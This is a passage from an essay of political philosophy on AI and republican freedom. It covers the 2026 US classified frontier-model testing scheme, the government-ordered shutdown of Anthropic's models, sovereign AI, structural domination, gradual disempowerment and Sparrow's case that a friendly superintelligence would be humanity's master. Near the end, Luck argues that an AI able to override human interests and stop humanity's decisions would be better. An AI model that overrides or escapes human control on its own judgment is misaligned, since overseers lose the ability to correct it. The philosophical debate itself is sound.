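Citizens can also lose control of their government when they can't see the rules it applies. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), an executive order President Donald Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models. The process also sets how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model", a determination the director of the NSA makes after consulting other officials.

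The order also directed the agencies to design a voluntary scheme with AI developers. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The order does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval of new models, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court.

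The government had substantial reasons for the order. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help both attackers and defenders, and early access gives defenders time to prepare. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) presents the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity, protect critical infrastructure and keep the country's lead in AI. The intended beneficiaries include rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The government also had good reason to keep the tests secret, since publishing them could show attackers which methods worry it and let developers train their models to get the desired score. The administration kept the scheme voluntary because it thinks burdensome regulation stifles innovation.

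The agencies finished the framework by their 1 August deadline, but the White House would not reveal its contents, who had seen it or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models but did not name the companies taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*). The framework was still unpublished on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). By then federal agencies faced a lawsuit, and *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework* (Hale, 2026) reported allegations that the scheme could be hiding corruption and the manipulation of AI.

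Stanger (2026), in *The AI stack’s architecture is a constitution. It’s being written without us*, compares the scheme to China's, in which the Cyberspace Administration reviews models before release and privately negotiates the real terms with a few favoured companies. Stanger objects that secret rules administered by a security agency leave people with no exit, vote or appeal. The comparison goes too far in one respect, because an American developer can decline to take part and still release its model, and critics can publish their objections and go to court.

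But a company may find it hard to refuse a government that has other ways to hurt it. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, and any developer deciding whether to cooperate with the NSA would know this. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026), the law firm Skadden says it thinks the scheme could become a basis for more substantial federal oversight, and suggests that developers consider allowing for the 30 days in their release plans.

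The order affects ordinary citizens less directly. It gives the NSA no authority over what they say or read, and waiting another month for a new model does not infringe a basic liberty. The republican complaint is that citizens can't see the rules and so can't contest them. Even if officials run the scheme properly, people outside it can't tell whether the threshold is sensible, whether officials apply it equally to rival companies, or whether they ask for changes unrelated to security.

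Secrecy does not always have this result, since democracies let selected legislators and judges examine military secrets. But the order assigns the work entirely to the executive branch and names no outside body to review the NSA director's decisions. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes ways to strengthen the order, starting from a similar concern that the public should not have to rely on faith in institutions when it could have verifiable evidence.

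### What makes a people free

However weak these checks are, Americans can vote out the government that signed the order, while many people in other countries use the same models and have no such vote. Republicans have thought about foreign power as long as they have thought about masters and slaves. According to Oxford University's politics blog, the republican concept of freedom emerged in ancient Greece, when the prospect of Persian rule made people value governing themselves. *Free states for free citizens!?* quotes Skinner's view that people can live as free citizens only in a free state.

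In 2010 Pettit developed this idea into a republican law of peoples, under which everyone should belong to at least one people whose members are not dominated, and these free peoples should not be dominated by one another or by global bodies. A country with an excellent constitution may still have to do what a powerful neighbour wants, and a fully independent country may be ruled by a tyrant. Multinational companies and international agencies, as well as other states, can dominate a people from outside. Laborde and Miriam Ronzoni took a similar position in 2016, defending states as the setting in which citizens can be free, though some other republicans would prefer a decentralised global republic.

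Pettit's *Just Freedom* proposes the straight talk test as an international counterpart to the eyeball test. Peoples are free in relation to one another if their representatives can speak frankly without having to flatter or defer to the stronger side. As with individuals, this does not require equal wealth or power. Small countries often speak frankly to large ones when treaties, shared institutions or alliances with other small countries protect them.

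Pettit extends the claim to non-domination only to states that represent their people. Gädeke (2016) argues in *The Domination of States* that outsiders who dominate even an unrepresentative state also dominate its people, because they gain power over the people's most fundamental collective capacity, which is to constitute their own political order. This disagreement would matter if a democracy cut off an autocrat's access to AI. His subjects might be glad if his police had been using it to track dissidents. But they would also lose any benefits from its use in hospitals and schools, and they would have had no more say in the foreign government's decision than in the autocrat's decisions.

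### Who controls the models, chips and data centres

A country can depend on foreigners for AI models, for the chips that train and run them, and for the data centres that house the chips. Stead and Hobbs give figures on how few companies control the chips and data centres. In the first quarter of 2026, Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Amazon, Microsoft and Google together control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity.

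These shares are by company and don't show how much capacity is in each country. But Nvidia and the three cloud companies are all American, so the US government can give orders to the firms that control most of the world's AI computing capacity, including many machines abroad. Governments also have some power over data centres in their own countries, though they can't make a foreign company keep its best models running there.

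The kind of dependence affects how much power a supplier's government has. If relations between that government and a hospital's own government broke down, a hospital that uses a model over the internet could lose it within hours. A hospital that runs an open-weight model on its own chips could keep using it, but might struggle to replace the chips. The United States also depends on Taiwan, because American chip designers need TSMC's factories. This gives Taiwan some leverage over the United States, which most countries that rely on American AI don't have.

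The United States encourages other countries to rely on its AI. *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack*, a White House order from July 2025, aims to spread American AI around the world and make other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries. Many countries may gain from the offer, but on the republican view of freedom, switching from a Chinese supplier to an American one replaces one potential master with another unless the customers also get some control over the terms.

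### Government cut-offs in 2025 and 2026

The clearest example of this power came on 12 June 2026, when the US government directed Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had publicly launched Fable 5 three days earlier. The ban covered citizens of allied countries, foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. SiliconANGLE's *White House forces Anthropic to disable new frontier models* (2026) reports that restricting use by nationality alone was difficult, so Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available.

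The government feared that people could bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the letter gave no specifics, and that the technique it had been shown found only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent process. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reported complaints from both supporters and opponents of AI regulation.

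On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers (Fortune, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added more safeguards (Washington Examiner, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*). Fable 5 returned the next day. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Bove, 2026).

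The practical harm was probably limited, because few people could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, and they could use other models while it was gone. But the episode showed that the government could send one unpublished letter and remove a product from users worldwide the same evening. A foreign ministry planning to build its services on American AI would have learned that its access depended on American officials' view of American interests.

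The power behind the order seems more arbitrary, in the republican sense, for foreign users than for Americans. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) says the order most likely rested on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets the Commerce Department tell a company privately that it needs a licence for certain exports. Americans have some control over this power because Congress passed the law and can amend it, though the act exempts most decisions under it from the usual statutory review by courts. Foreign users have none of the protections that Pettit relies on to stop a state from dominating its own citizens. They cannot vote for Congress and had no hearing before the order, so they were subject to a power they could not check, even if the government was right about the risk.

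Just Security calls the breadth of the June order unprecedented, but the department had regularly used private letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the government now required a licence for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under earlier limits. By July Nvidia said the government had assured it of licences. Chinese companies could do little about either decision. The United States had security reasons for keeping chips from a military rival. China is also powerful enough to retaliate, so its relationship with Washington is less one-sided than a small ally's.

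The "AI diffusion" rule, which never took effect, may illustrate the republican view better. The outgoing Biden administration published it in January 2025, and it would have capped exports of advanced chips to most countries, including some American allies. In May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled American innovation and burdened American companies. The affected countries were spared the caps for reasons that had little to do with them, and a later administration could bring the caps back, so Pettit would say they gained latitude rather than freedom.

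A government can argue convincingly that declining to sell a new AI system abroad isn't interference, because no country has a right to another country's inventions. The argument is less convincing when the government switches off a service that foreign hospitals or ministries already run on, because this takes away something they have, just as closing a bookkeeper's AI account takes away something she has. It is weaker still when the government has encouraged other countries to rely on that service.

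### A foreign master or a domestic one

Many governments have responded by planning their own AI, often called sovereign AI. In Carnegie Council's *Geopolitics in an Era of AGI* (2025), a panel discussion, Trisha Ray of the Atlantic Council said that India was preparing to launch its own language models. She added that few countries could or should build every part of the technology, so most would have to choose what to build and what to buy, and some might not have that choice. The moderator, Eleonore Fournier-Tombs, said that most delegations to international organisations probably now use AI to help prepare for negotiations. She wondered whether states that expressed their views through such tools would still truly represent their people. Ray advised against relying on any single model.

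A national model running on a country's own computers would stop a foreign government from switching it off overnight. The country would still need foreign chips when the old ones wore out, but it would have time to find another supplier or negotiate. This would make the people freer as a whole, though it does much less to show that its individual members are free.

Citizens' own government may be a more dangerous master than a foreign company. An American company can withdraw an assistant from a user in another country, but it can't arrest him for what he asked. A ministry that runs a national assistant might be able to read his questions, compare them with his tax and travel records, shape the answers he gets, and have him arrested. A dissident could reasonably prefer to depend on the foreign company. A national model would be a success under the old republican idea of freedom from alien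 rule, but Pettit's idea of freedom also requires that citizens be protected from their own state.

The best reply on behalf of national programmes is that a state under democratic control doesn't dominate its citizens. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit considers several grounds on which a state might justify its power, including its benefits and the merits of its rulers, and argues that only popular control ensures that individuals are not dominated. By this standard, a useful national model and honest engineers are not enough. Elections alone are not enough either, since few people vote on the basis of how a ministry configures its software. Citizens would also need published rules on what the model may refuse to discuss, an independent body to hear complaints, and a legal barrier between their conversations and the police. With these, they would have control over the national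 model that they could hardly get over a foreign one.

Stanger thinks Taiwan shows that citizens can take a more direct part. When fake investment videos spread there in 2024, the government used a text-message lottery to recruit a representative group of 447 people to discuss online what platforms should do. Many at first favoured mandatory transparency about algorithms, but support fell by 27.5 points after they considered the trade-offs. Nearly nine in ten wanted platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. Within months the government wrote their concerns into a law against fraud.

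This is good evidence that ordinary people can make considered decisions about AI policy. It is weaker evidence that they control that policy, because the government chose to consult them and, as far as Stanger's account shows, could have ignored the result. Stanger also cites a rise in public trust in Taiwan's government, from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020 according to its former digital minister, Audrey Tang. But a slave may trust a kind master, so trust doesn't measure freedom either.

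Stanger would rather give control to local institutions than to a ministry. A public library, for example, could run a small AI system trained on local records, with a fixed limit on its computing power. It would shut down after three years unless the library's board voted to renew it. This comes closer to Pettit's idea of control, because the system stops by default and the people responsible for it are near enough to question. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. But a library's system would not replace the most capable models, and the library would still have to buy chips from the same few companies.

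## The view that people can be dominated by a system with no master

Much of the pressure to rely on AI has no identifiable source, unlike the power of a company that can close a user's account or a foreign government that could cut off a ministry's access. An employer may require workers to use AI because competitors use it, and the competitors may give the same reason. Some republicans, often called radical republicans, think people in this position can be unfree even though no particular person or firm is their master. This is usually called structural domination, and defenders of the idea disagree about how far it can exist without dominators. Pettit and his frequent co-author Frank Lovett think it cannot exist without them.

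### Workers who must find a master

The argument has roots in the American labour movement. *From Slavery to the Cooperative Commonwealth* (Gourevitch, 2015) reconstructs it from the speeches and newspapers of the Knights of Labor, an organisation founded in Philadelphia in 1869 that had more than 700,000 members at its peak in 1886. Their opponents said that a wage worker was free because he owned his labour and could sell it to anyone. The Knights replied that he couldn't decline to sell it, because he had nothing else to sell, unlike an artisan with his own tools, who could turn down a job and still eat. The wage worker could leave any one employer but not all of them, so he had to accept "a boss or master", as their journal put it. A few workers might become owners, but not all of them could.

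Gourevitch says that this domination has many agents, namely everyone who defends a distribution of property that leaves most people with none. He denies that the structure itself is an agent. Some of these agents acted against sugar workers in Louisiana in 1887. The workers, many of them employed by their former slave masters, had struck for higher wages, paid in money instead of tickets for the plantation store. The state militia broke the strike and drove thousands of strikers into Thibodaux, where white vigilantes killed an unknown number over three days.

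Bryan (2022), in *Structural Domination and Freedom in the Labor Market*, defends Gourevitch's conclusion with a different argument. Gourevitch treats forcing people to sell their labour as a kind of interference, which requires a looser idea of intention than Pettit's, since the owners need only intend to defend private ownership. Bryan thinks we should ask instead whether people need others' cooperation or permission to make a living, and whether they have any control over the terms. By this test, a self-employed developer may still be unfree, even with a basic income, because Apple and Google decide which apps their stores will carry.

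Bryan's test suits AI, since someone may own a laptop, work for herself and still be unable to compete without a company's model. But the app stores are a poor example of domination without a master, because Apple and Google know exactly what they can do. Bryan's better example is the 2017 contest for Amazon's second headquarters, in which 238 American cities bid with offers that included tax breaks and renamed streets. No city needed Amazon in particular, but each needed investment from someone and had to make itself attractive to get it. The difficulty is deciding which kinds of dependence count as domination. Every shop needs customers, who may stay away for any reason or none, but it would be odd to say that they dominate the shopkeeper.

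### Markets, habits and standing

William Clare Roberts reads Karl Marx as saying that the market dominates the masters too. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains this view, a slave cannot act on his own judgement because he depends on his master's will, and a producer in a market cannot do so because he must make whatever is most profitable or lose his business to those who do. He cannot contest this pressure from within the market, since selling something better or cheaper only puts the same pressure on everyone else. In *Dismantling Domination*, an interview with Polychroniou about his book on Marx, Roberts said that this impersonal domination transforms the other kinds people experience. For example, a factory owner who bullies the staff is still a master, but one who would like to treat them better may be unable to afford it. Bruno Leipold, quoted in Spectre's *Marx’s Republican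 Communism*, also thinks Marx moved from the arbitrary power of individuals to power exercised through property and market forces.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that warehouses where software assigns the work and cuts the hours of people who fall behind are a modern case of domination without a master. But the company is still the boss in these warehouses, just as Uber is for its drivers. Competition between warehouses, which may make the company afraid to switch off the software, is closer to what Roberts has in mind.

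Power can also affect what people want. Thompson (2018), in *The two faces of domination in republican political theory*, distinguishes extractive domination, in which some people draw benefits from others, from constitutive domination, in which a community's norms and values shape how its members reason. For example, someone who would be ashamed to be a slacker may take any job, however pointless, without a boss pushing him. Every society shapes its members' values, so Thompson separates domination from an ordinary upbringing by whether a select group shapes the norms in its own interest, which means his account still requires agents who dominate.

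Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan begin with people's standing in society instead of their choices. In *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020), Gädeke imagines an armed man in a park. Pettit says the man dominates his victim, but Gädeke thinks that depends on the society around them. If the police and passers-by would act against him, he is dangerous, but his power depends on opportunity and ends when someone turns up. In a sexist society that tolerates attacks on women, he has power over women no matter who turns up, because nobody will punish him. Gädeke counts only this second kind of power as domination.

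She then describes a woman in the sexist society who works at a helpdesk for women, lives in a women's housing project and has no man in her life with power over her. For Pettit, this woman is only at risk of domination. Gädeke says the woman already suffers "systemic domination", because the norms around her deny her any authority over how others see and treat her. Countless people keep these norms going through their everyday conduct, though none of them is her master.

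Hasan goes further, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and claims that individuals as such never dominate anyone. He objects to the view that structures merely supply people with power, because it implies that a tyrant and a robber differ only in their means. Pettit can answer that the tyrant's power reaches further and lasts longer. But for Hasan and Gädeke, the difference that matters is that a whole society ranks the tyrant's subjects below him.

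### Platforms and their owners

*A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (Hoeksema, 2025) applies these ideas to digital platforms such as social networks. The dissertation opens with Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in October 2022, dismissed about half of its staff and let many banned users return. That December he asked users whether he should step down as its head, and 57.5% of more than 17 million votes were in favour. The following May he handed over the post of chief executive, but he still owned the company. A campaign against Musk would therefore miss part of the problem, which is that a position with this much power exists and can be bought.

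Hoeksema traces the position to the economics of platforms. A social network becomes more useful as more people join, so the largest tends to increase its lead, and investors will accept years of losses to own it. Other institutions then build on the dominant platforms. Many European governments, for instance, relied on software from Apple and Google for their Covid-19 contact-tracing apps. People who click through one consent notice after another also come to accept the arrangement as normal. This is what Thompson calls constitutive domination. Hoeksema therefore puts little faith in consent or in users' ability to leave, and prefers communal ownership of digital infrastructure.

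The diagnosis fits AI only in part. Training the best models takes a lot of money and computing power, which favours large firms, but an AI model does not become useful to someone mainly because her friends use it. Hoeksema also leaves open whether structures dominate people or only give power to those who do, on the grounds that the answer does not change the argument about platforms. That is reasonable when there is a company to regulate or take into common ownership, but the question is harder to leave open when no one controls what people depend on.

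### The island after the masters leave

Lovett's *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) gives the best-known reply to the structural view. Lovett imagines an island where a few masters own many slaves, then repent and sail away. The former slaves may go hungry for years because of what slavery did to them, but Lovett says that nobody dominates them any longer, since nobody on the island has arbitrary power over them. On this view, laws, markets and customs matter because they put some people in the power of others, and the people with that power do the dominating. Hasan calls this the facilitation view.

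One reason to think that domination requires a master is that a complaint of domination is a complaint against someone. A theory that finds domination wherever social arrangements leave people badly off loses the distinction between being subject to a master and suffering a drought, which gave the idea of domination much of its force. Such a theory also risks treating possible domination as actual. For Pettit, a possible future master is a concern only in proportion to how likely he is to appear, whereas people can object to an actual master however unlikely he is to interfere.

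Lovett's island example is less decisive than it looks, because when the masters sail away, so does everyone who would enforce their rights, and the former slaves can presumably farm the land. Suppose instead that the masters keep their title to the land and leave behind a constable who lets people onto the fields only if they sign up with one of several rival managers. The islanders can refuse any one manager but not all of them. This is the Knights' complaint, and Lovett's example doesn't answer it. The revised island shows that people can be unfree without having a particular master, but not that they can be unfree without any agent having power over them, since the constable still acts for the owners.

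### A translator and her agency

The dispute looks different when the employer is also under pressure. Suppose a translator would rather translate from scratch, but every agency in her field now expects her to correct AI drafts at a lower rate. The owner of her agency would happily let her work the old way, but the clients won't pay for it, and an agency that ignored them would close.

Part of her complaint can be explained without a theory of structures. The agency can dismiss her and the developer can change the model, so both may dominate her in the ordinary sense. But both powers could be checked. A strong union could protect her from the agency, and the agency could run an open-weight model, one that anyone can download, on its own computers, where the developer couldn't change it. Even then, she would still have to use AI or find another trade.

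On Pettit's view, she has lost a way of working that she valued, but nobody dominates her in this respect. Each client is only declining to buy something, and none can decide how she works. The political theorist Robert Taylor, whom Bryan discusses, goes further and claims that competition protects workers because it prevents any employer from imposing its will.

The agencies would dominate her if they stood together like the hostile customers in Pettit's café, all understanding that none of them would hire a translator who campaigned against AI. The Knights stayed secret for about a decade partly because they feared blacklists of this kind. Agencies that merely respond to the same prices have no such understanding.

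The structural theories also disagree about the translator. Gourevitch's theory explains why she needs an employer, but not why every employer wants her to use AI. For Thompson, it would matter whether she had come to think of her slower work as self-indulgent, and whether AI companies had encouraged that belief for their own benefit. Gädeke would ask whether the requirement to use AI lowers her standing. A rule for all translators might be no worse than the rules of a language, which Gädeke says constrain people without usually putting some below others. It would be worse if managers alone decided what counted as a good translation and dismissed the translators' objections as vanity.

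Roberts's Marx describes the case best, because neither she nor the agency can act on their own view of good work. If she started a cooperative that translated by hand, it would face the same clients. Still, it is unclear what "domination" adds to "compulsion" here, since a drought can also leave a farmer with no choice about what to plant. The difference is that people made the rules of the market and can change them. This gives her a claim to help from whoever can change them, usually the state, though that is different from a complaint about having a master. Pettit agrees that the state should help those whose skills a new technology makes worthless.

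### When nobody needs the work

Many more people could end up in the translator's position. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues argue that humanity could permanently lose its influence over the economy, the state and culture even if no AI system seized power and nobody planned the result.

The argument starts with why these systems serve people as well as they do. People deliberately control them to some extent, by voting and choosing what to buy. The systems also depend on people. Firms need workers, who spend their wages, so other firms make what workers want. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, so they can't ignore these people altogether. Stories and customs have depended on human minds to spread.

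If AI does all this work better and more cheaply, people are no longer needed, and their deliberate control weakens as a result. People without wages have little to spend, so producing things for them is less profitable. A government that gets its revenue from AI companies and polices the streets with machines has less reason to listen to voters, even if it still holds elections. AI systems may write much of what people read, and ideas may spread among these systems whether or not the ideas benefit people.

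Each of these changes makes the others easier. Companies that profit from automation can lobby against limits on it, and people who have grown up with AI may see little point in limits. A firm that kept its human staff on principle would lose business to one that didn't, and a country that slowed down would fear its rivals. By contrast, in Stead and Hobbs's account of concentrated power, a leader uses loyal AI to do without reluctant officials.

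The argument is a forecast. Competition clearly pushes firms to adopt whatever cuts their costs, but it is less certain that voters would let their power decline while they could still use it to tax AI companies and share out the proceeds. Kulveit and colleagues can reply that the companies' political influence would grow as the voters' shrank. The outcome would depend on how quickly each change happened, which the proposed mechanism doesn't determine.

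Much of this would be domination even on the standard view. If citizens lost control of the state, it would dominate them even if it harmed nobody and paid everyone a generous income. Large companies that escaped regulation would be in a similar position. Removing the checks on existing institutions would be enough for domination, so gradual disempowerment need not create a new master.

The standard view would stop applying at a later stage if officials wanted to restore human control over the economy but couldn't, because their country would collapse or fall to a rival, and company directors were just as helpless. Pettit and Lovett would have to call this a loss of power with no dominator, unless the AI systems were themselves agents, which is a separate dispute. Marx, as Roberts reads him, would call it domination and count the directors among its victims. Gädeke's account captures one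 part of it well, since institutions would no longer have reason to listen to people. But in her examples, the norms that lower some people's standing also raise that of others, whereas here everyone might lose standing.

Which of these descriptions is right affects whom people can blame and what they should do. If governments and AI companies dominate them, people can blame those bodies, and the remedy is to restore the checks. If Gourevitch is right, they can also blame everyone who defends a system in which a few people own the machines. His article *Labor Republicanism and the Transformation of Work* (2013) rejects the view that a basic income is enough to make workers free, because the labour republicans wanted cooperative production in place of wages. The equivalent today would be cooperative or public ownership of AI and the computers that run it. His case would be stronger if there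 were no jobs to leave, because people would then depend on whoever paid the basic income.

If there is no dominator, nobody wrongs people by holding power over them, though governments may have wronged them by failing to act in time. The remedy would be more like flood defence than the abolition of slavery. Governments could monitor how much influence people still have over each system, limit AI's role where that influence is failing, and make agreements so that no country has to race the others. Kulveit and colleagues also call for monitoring and for limits on AI's influence. These measures could matter more than ending many actual cases of domination, because people's loss of influence would affect nearly everyone and might be permanent.

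People would need leverage to win any of these remedies. The Louisiana sugar workers had leverage because the cane would be lost if nobody cut it before the frost, but they were still defeated. A strike threat has no force when nobody needs the workers, so people who want control over an automated economy have good reason to secure it while others still need their work.

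## The view that even a kind superintelligence would be a master

People who lost their influence over an automated economy might still live well if the AI running it cared about them. Many researchers who worry about superintelligence, an AI that far exceeds human ability in virtually all domains, have therefore tried to work out how to build one that would care. Sparrow (2023) argues in *Friendly AI will still be our master* that people would not be free even if these researchers succeeded.

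Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, takes his central image from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In 1970 Minsky told *Life* magazine that if computers ever took over, people might never regain control and would survive only as long as the computers allowed it. "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets," he added. Others have worried that the computers might treat people worse than that, but Sparrow objects even to being kept as a pet. He takes no position on whether anyone will build a superintelligence and asks only what would follow if someone did.

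### Why kindness and consultation are not enough

Sparrow applies Pettit's 1997 definition of domination to pets. An owner may let a dog roam the house freely, but the dog can do so only as long as the owner allows it. People living under a superintelligence that could interfere in anything they did would be in the same position.

One could object that a friendly AI's power wouldn't be arbitrary under the definition Sparrow quotes, because the AI would track people's interests. Sparrow replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, and that power that serves people's interests leaves them free only if they could resist it. This reply fits Pettit's later requirement of control better than it fits the quoted definition.

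The AI might also ask people what they want before it acts. Sparrow considers a version of this idea from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which the AI carries out human decisions as an executive carries out the laws of a legislature. Sparrow grants that AI can often work this way, but he says that power must be "hostage to reason", which requires more than a willingness to listen. A government has to justify itself in terms its citizens accept, and if it fails, they must be able to stop it, ultimately by overthrowing it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence, so it would still be their master even if it consulted everybody.

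This step assumes that a superintelligence could defeat any attempt to limit its power, which Sparrow calls an article of faith among writers on the subject. He adapts his argument to their view, since they worry about making the AI friendly because they expect to be unable to restrain it. If people could still reliably correct the AI or switch it off, it would be closer to a very capable servant.

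Overthrow may also seem too demanding a test, because few citizens could defeat a modern army. Pettit relies much more on elections, courts and protest. But those checks work partly because a government needs soldiers and officials. A superintelligence that ran its own machines wouldn't need them, so it could ignore a lost election, which most governments can't.

### An AI that could not want to do harm

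Some researchers hope for a stronger guarantee, an AI that starts out wanting to serve humanity and never wants to change. Sparrow admits that this possibility pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits. He answers that even if the AI will never want to harm people, they still depend on what it wants as long as it could harm them, just as a slave depends on the wishes of a kind master.

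Sparrow thinks an AI designed so that it could not have harmful desires would leave people free, but he doubts that this is a real option. An AI with such limits might not be an agent, or genuinely intelligent. Even if it were, people probably could not impose the limits on a superintelligence. Fixing its motives would also fix its idea of what is good for people, which might be wrong. He compares this danger to Nick Bostrom's example of an AI that is meant to make paperclips and uses people as raw material.

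The doubt about agency is the weakest of these. Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University in Australia, points out in a reply to Sparrow that most people are incapable of wanting to torture a child for fun. Nobody concludes from this that they aren't agents. Pettit's theory also allows for this case, since his one exception for inner restraints covers people with a deep neurosis, who are still agents.

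The worry about fixed interests is more serious. Suppose engineers in 1800 had built an AI that could not act against human interests as the engineers understood them. Without any malice, it might have protected the property of slave owners and the legal power of husbands forever. The AI could avoid this only if its idea of human interests could change, and then it matters who could change it. If the company that built the AI could change it, that company would have power over everyone else. If the AI could change it by itself, its motives would no longer be a guarantee. If everyone affected shared in the decision, they would have real control, but their freedom would come from that control and not from the AI's fixed good nature.

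### Looking a superintelligence in the eye

Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. He notes that a superintelligence probably won't have eyes, and that looking into its security cameras is unlikely to reassure anyone. People would have a strong incentive to please it, as cats and dogs please the owners who feed them. People would also find it hard to make plans while wondering how it might react.

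Sparrow treats the test as showing whether people feel dominated, and assumes that such feelings are usually accurate. Pettit's version, which doesn't depend on feelings, suits the argument better, because people who grew up under a kind superintelligence might not fear it.

Sparrow says that people can't have a relationship of equals with a superintelligence because they won't be its equals. But unequal ability doesn't by itself mean unequal standing, since someone of ordinary intelligence can have the same standing as a Nobel prizewinner. The philosopher Niko Kolodny, whose work Pettit discusses in *Domination and Subordination*, thinks people have a more serious complaint about being another person's inferior than about being subject to that person's power. But he holds that only individual human beings can stand in this relation to each other. On his view, a superintelligence could subject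 people to an alien power, which may be bad enough, but it could not make them its inferiors in the sense he most objects to. The comparison with pets is partly about rank, so it may make Sparrow's case seem stronger than it is, though his argument requires only that the AI's power is unchecked.

Sparrow concludes that if research on AI might lead to a superintelligence, concern for freedom gives people a strong reason to stop it. He suggests that the world might treat the pursuit of AI as it treats work on chemical and biological weapons. He suspects that writers on friendly AI have missed the problem partly because they think of freedom as the absence of interference, and partly because some of their funding comes from technology companies and their founders, who already have great power over users. These reasons may explain why the writers overlooked his argument, but they don't support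 the argument itself.

He also calls work on friendliness a distraction, which is harder to accept. Even on Pettit's account, a reluctant master is less bad than an eager one. If somebody is likely to build a superintelligence even if philosophers advise against it, it matters a great deal whether that system is kind.

### Luck's parallel with God

Luck's reply begins with an analogy about flying. People board planes despite the small chance of a crash because they can normally expect to arrive safely. If the best they could hope for were a hijacking that everyone survived after a few traumatic days, they would refuse to board, however unlikely a crash was. Sparrow's argument implies that developing superintelligence is like boarding the second plane. Others welcome the prospect of living under a kind superintelligence. Steve Wozniak, who co-founded Apple, said in 2015 that people would want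 to be "the family pet".

Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets out Sparrow's argument in roughly these steps:

1. We should want to be free.
2. If so, we should want nothing to dominate us.
3. If we should want nothing to dominate us, we should not want there to be a friendly superintelligence.
4. Therefore we should not want there to be one.

The third step depends on two further claims. One is that people who don't want to be dominated should not want anything to exist that could interfere arbitrarily in their choices. The other is that even a friendly superintelligence could interfere in this way.

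Luck then replaces the AI in the argument with God. If the argument works, it seems to show that people should not want God to exist, whether or not God does, so anyone who hopes there is a God must find a mistake in it. Luck thinks the comparison is useful because philosophers have spent well over a thousand years thinking about agents far more powerful than people. Pettit invited a similar comparison in 1997, when he wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he described.

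The God of the Book of Job, who has a part in the death of Job's children, would obviously be a master in Pettit's sense. Luck uses a more promising conception from the philosopher Richard Swinburne. Swinburne's God is all-powerful, all-knowing and perfectly free, and therefore perfectly good, because such an agent would know the best action and no irrational influence could keep it from acting accordingly. Luck's argument requires only that this God could intervene in the world, even if it never does.

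Luck considers four ways to argue that Sparrow's reasons apply to the AI but not to God, and none succeeds. God's interference would always be well meant, but Sparrow says that benevolence doesn't help people who have no control over it. God might consult people before flooding the world, but they could not remove God from power if they disagreed. Sparrow's doubt about whether the AI would be an agent doesn't separate the two cases either. God cannot want anything immoral or irrational, yet philosophers don't usually think this prevents God from being an agent, so an AI that could not want to be unfriendly might be an agent too. People would fail the eyeball test with God even more clearly than with a superintelligence.

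The cases still differ in an important way, because nobody is deciding whether to create God, whereas Sparrow is advising people who can still choose not to create a superintelligence. Someone might be grateful for a good king she was born under and still oppose a plan to crown one. Swinburne's God is also good by nature, but an AI would be friendly only if its engineers had done their work well. So a believer could support a ban on superintelligence without wishing that God did not exist. These differences don't show that people would be free under God, so they don't refute Luck's logical point.

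### When a loss of freedom might be worth it

Luck's own solution is to weaken the first premise. He imagines two futures in which a friendly superintelligence helps humanity transform itself. In both, people become decadent and frightened, and decide to attack any alien civilisation that might have a superintelligence of its own. In the first future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humanity destroys or dominates all other sentient life. In the second, the AI is able to act against human interests and stops the attack. Luck says the second future is better, even though the AI dominates humanity in it.

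He concludes that people should want "optimal" rather than maximum freedom. They would be as free as possible while remaining subject to an agent that would interfere only when this was right. Such an agent would weigh the value of stepping in against the loss of freedom. It might leave alone a parent who scolded a child a little too harshly, but stop one who burned a child with a cigarette. The University of Cambridge's *Living with artificial intelligence* similarly says that machines morally better than people might stop people from being free to favour their own tribes, and that losing the freedom to behave badly isn't always a bad thing.

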